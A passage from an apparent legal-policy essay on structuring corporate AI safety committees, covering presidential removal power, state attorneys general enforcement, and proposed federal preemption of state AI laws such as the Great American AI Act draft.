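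One argument for putting the check inside the company is that the president can't dismiss an ordinary corporate director, even one who serves on an audit committee that federal law requires. But courts look beyond whether a body is called private. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated members of the board that oversees auditors as federal officers, as both sides in the case had agreed, even though Congress had set the board up as a private nonprofit. The Court then struck down some of their protection from removal.

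To avoid the same result, a statute should make safety committee members directors of a single company, paid by that company and with no power over anyone else. It would also be safer for a court to screen the company's nominees than to choose the members itself. A developer could still argue that members who enforce a federal safety law are federal officers. *Slaughter* left open how much protection Congress can give lower-ranking officers, so the outcome is uncertain. The president cannot remove state attorneys general, which is one reason to let them enforce a federal law too.

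### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law overriding them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and that an agency can override one only with authority from Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). *Ross* also makes it harder for the administration to win by arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce.

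Congress could quickly change what states may require. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would override state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The override would cover laws on AI development, and the bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, but the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws.

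A federal freeze on state laws about AI development could cover a state's safety committee requirement, even if Delaware wrote it into its corporate code. Supporters of such committees should therefore ask Congress to exempt state laws on corporate governance. Otherwise, the freeze could leave enforcement entirely to officials whom the president can dismiss.
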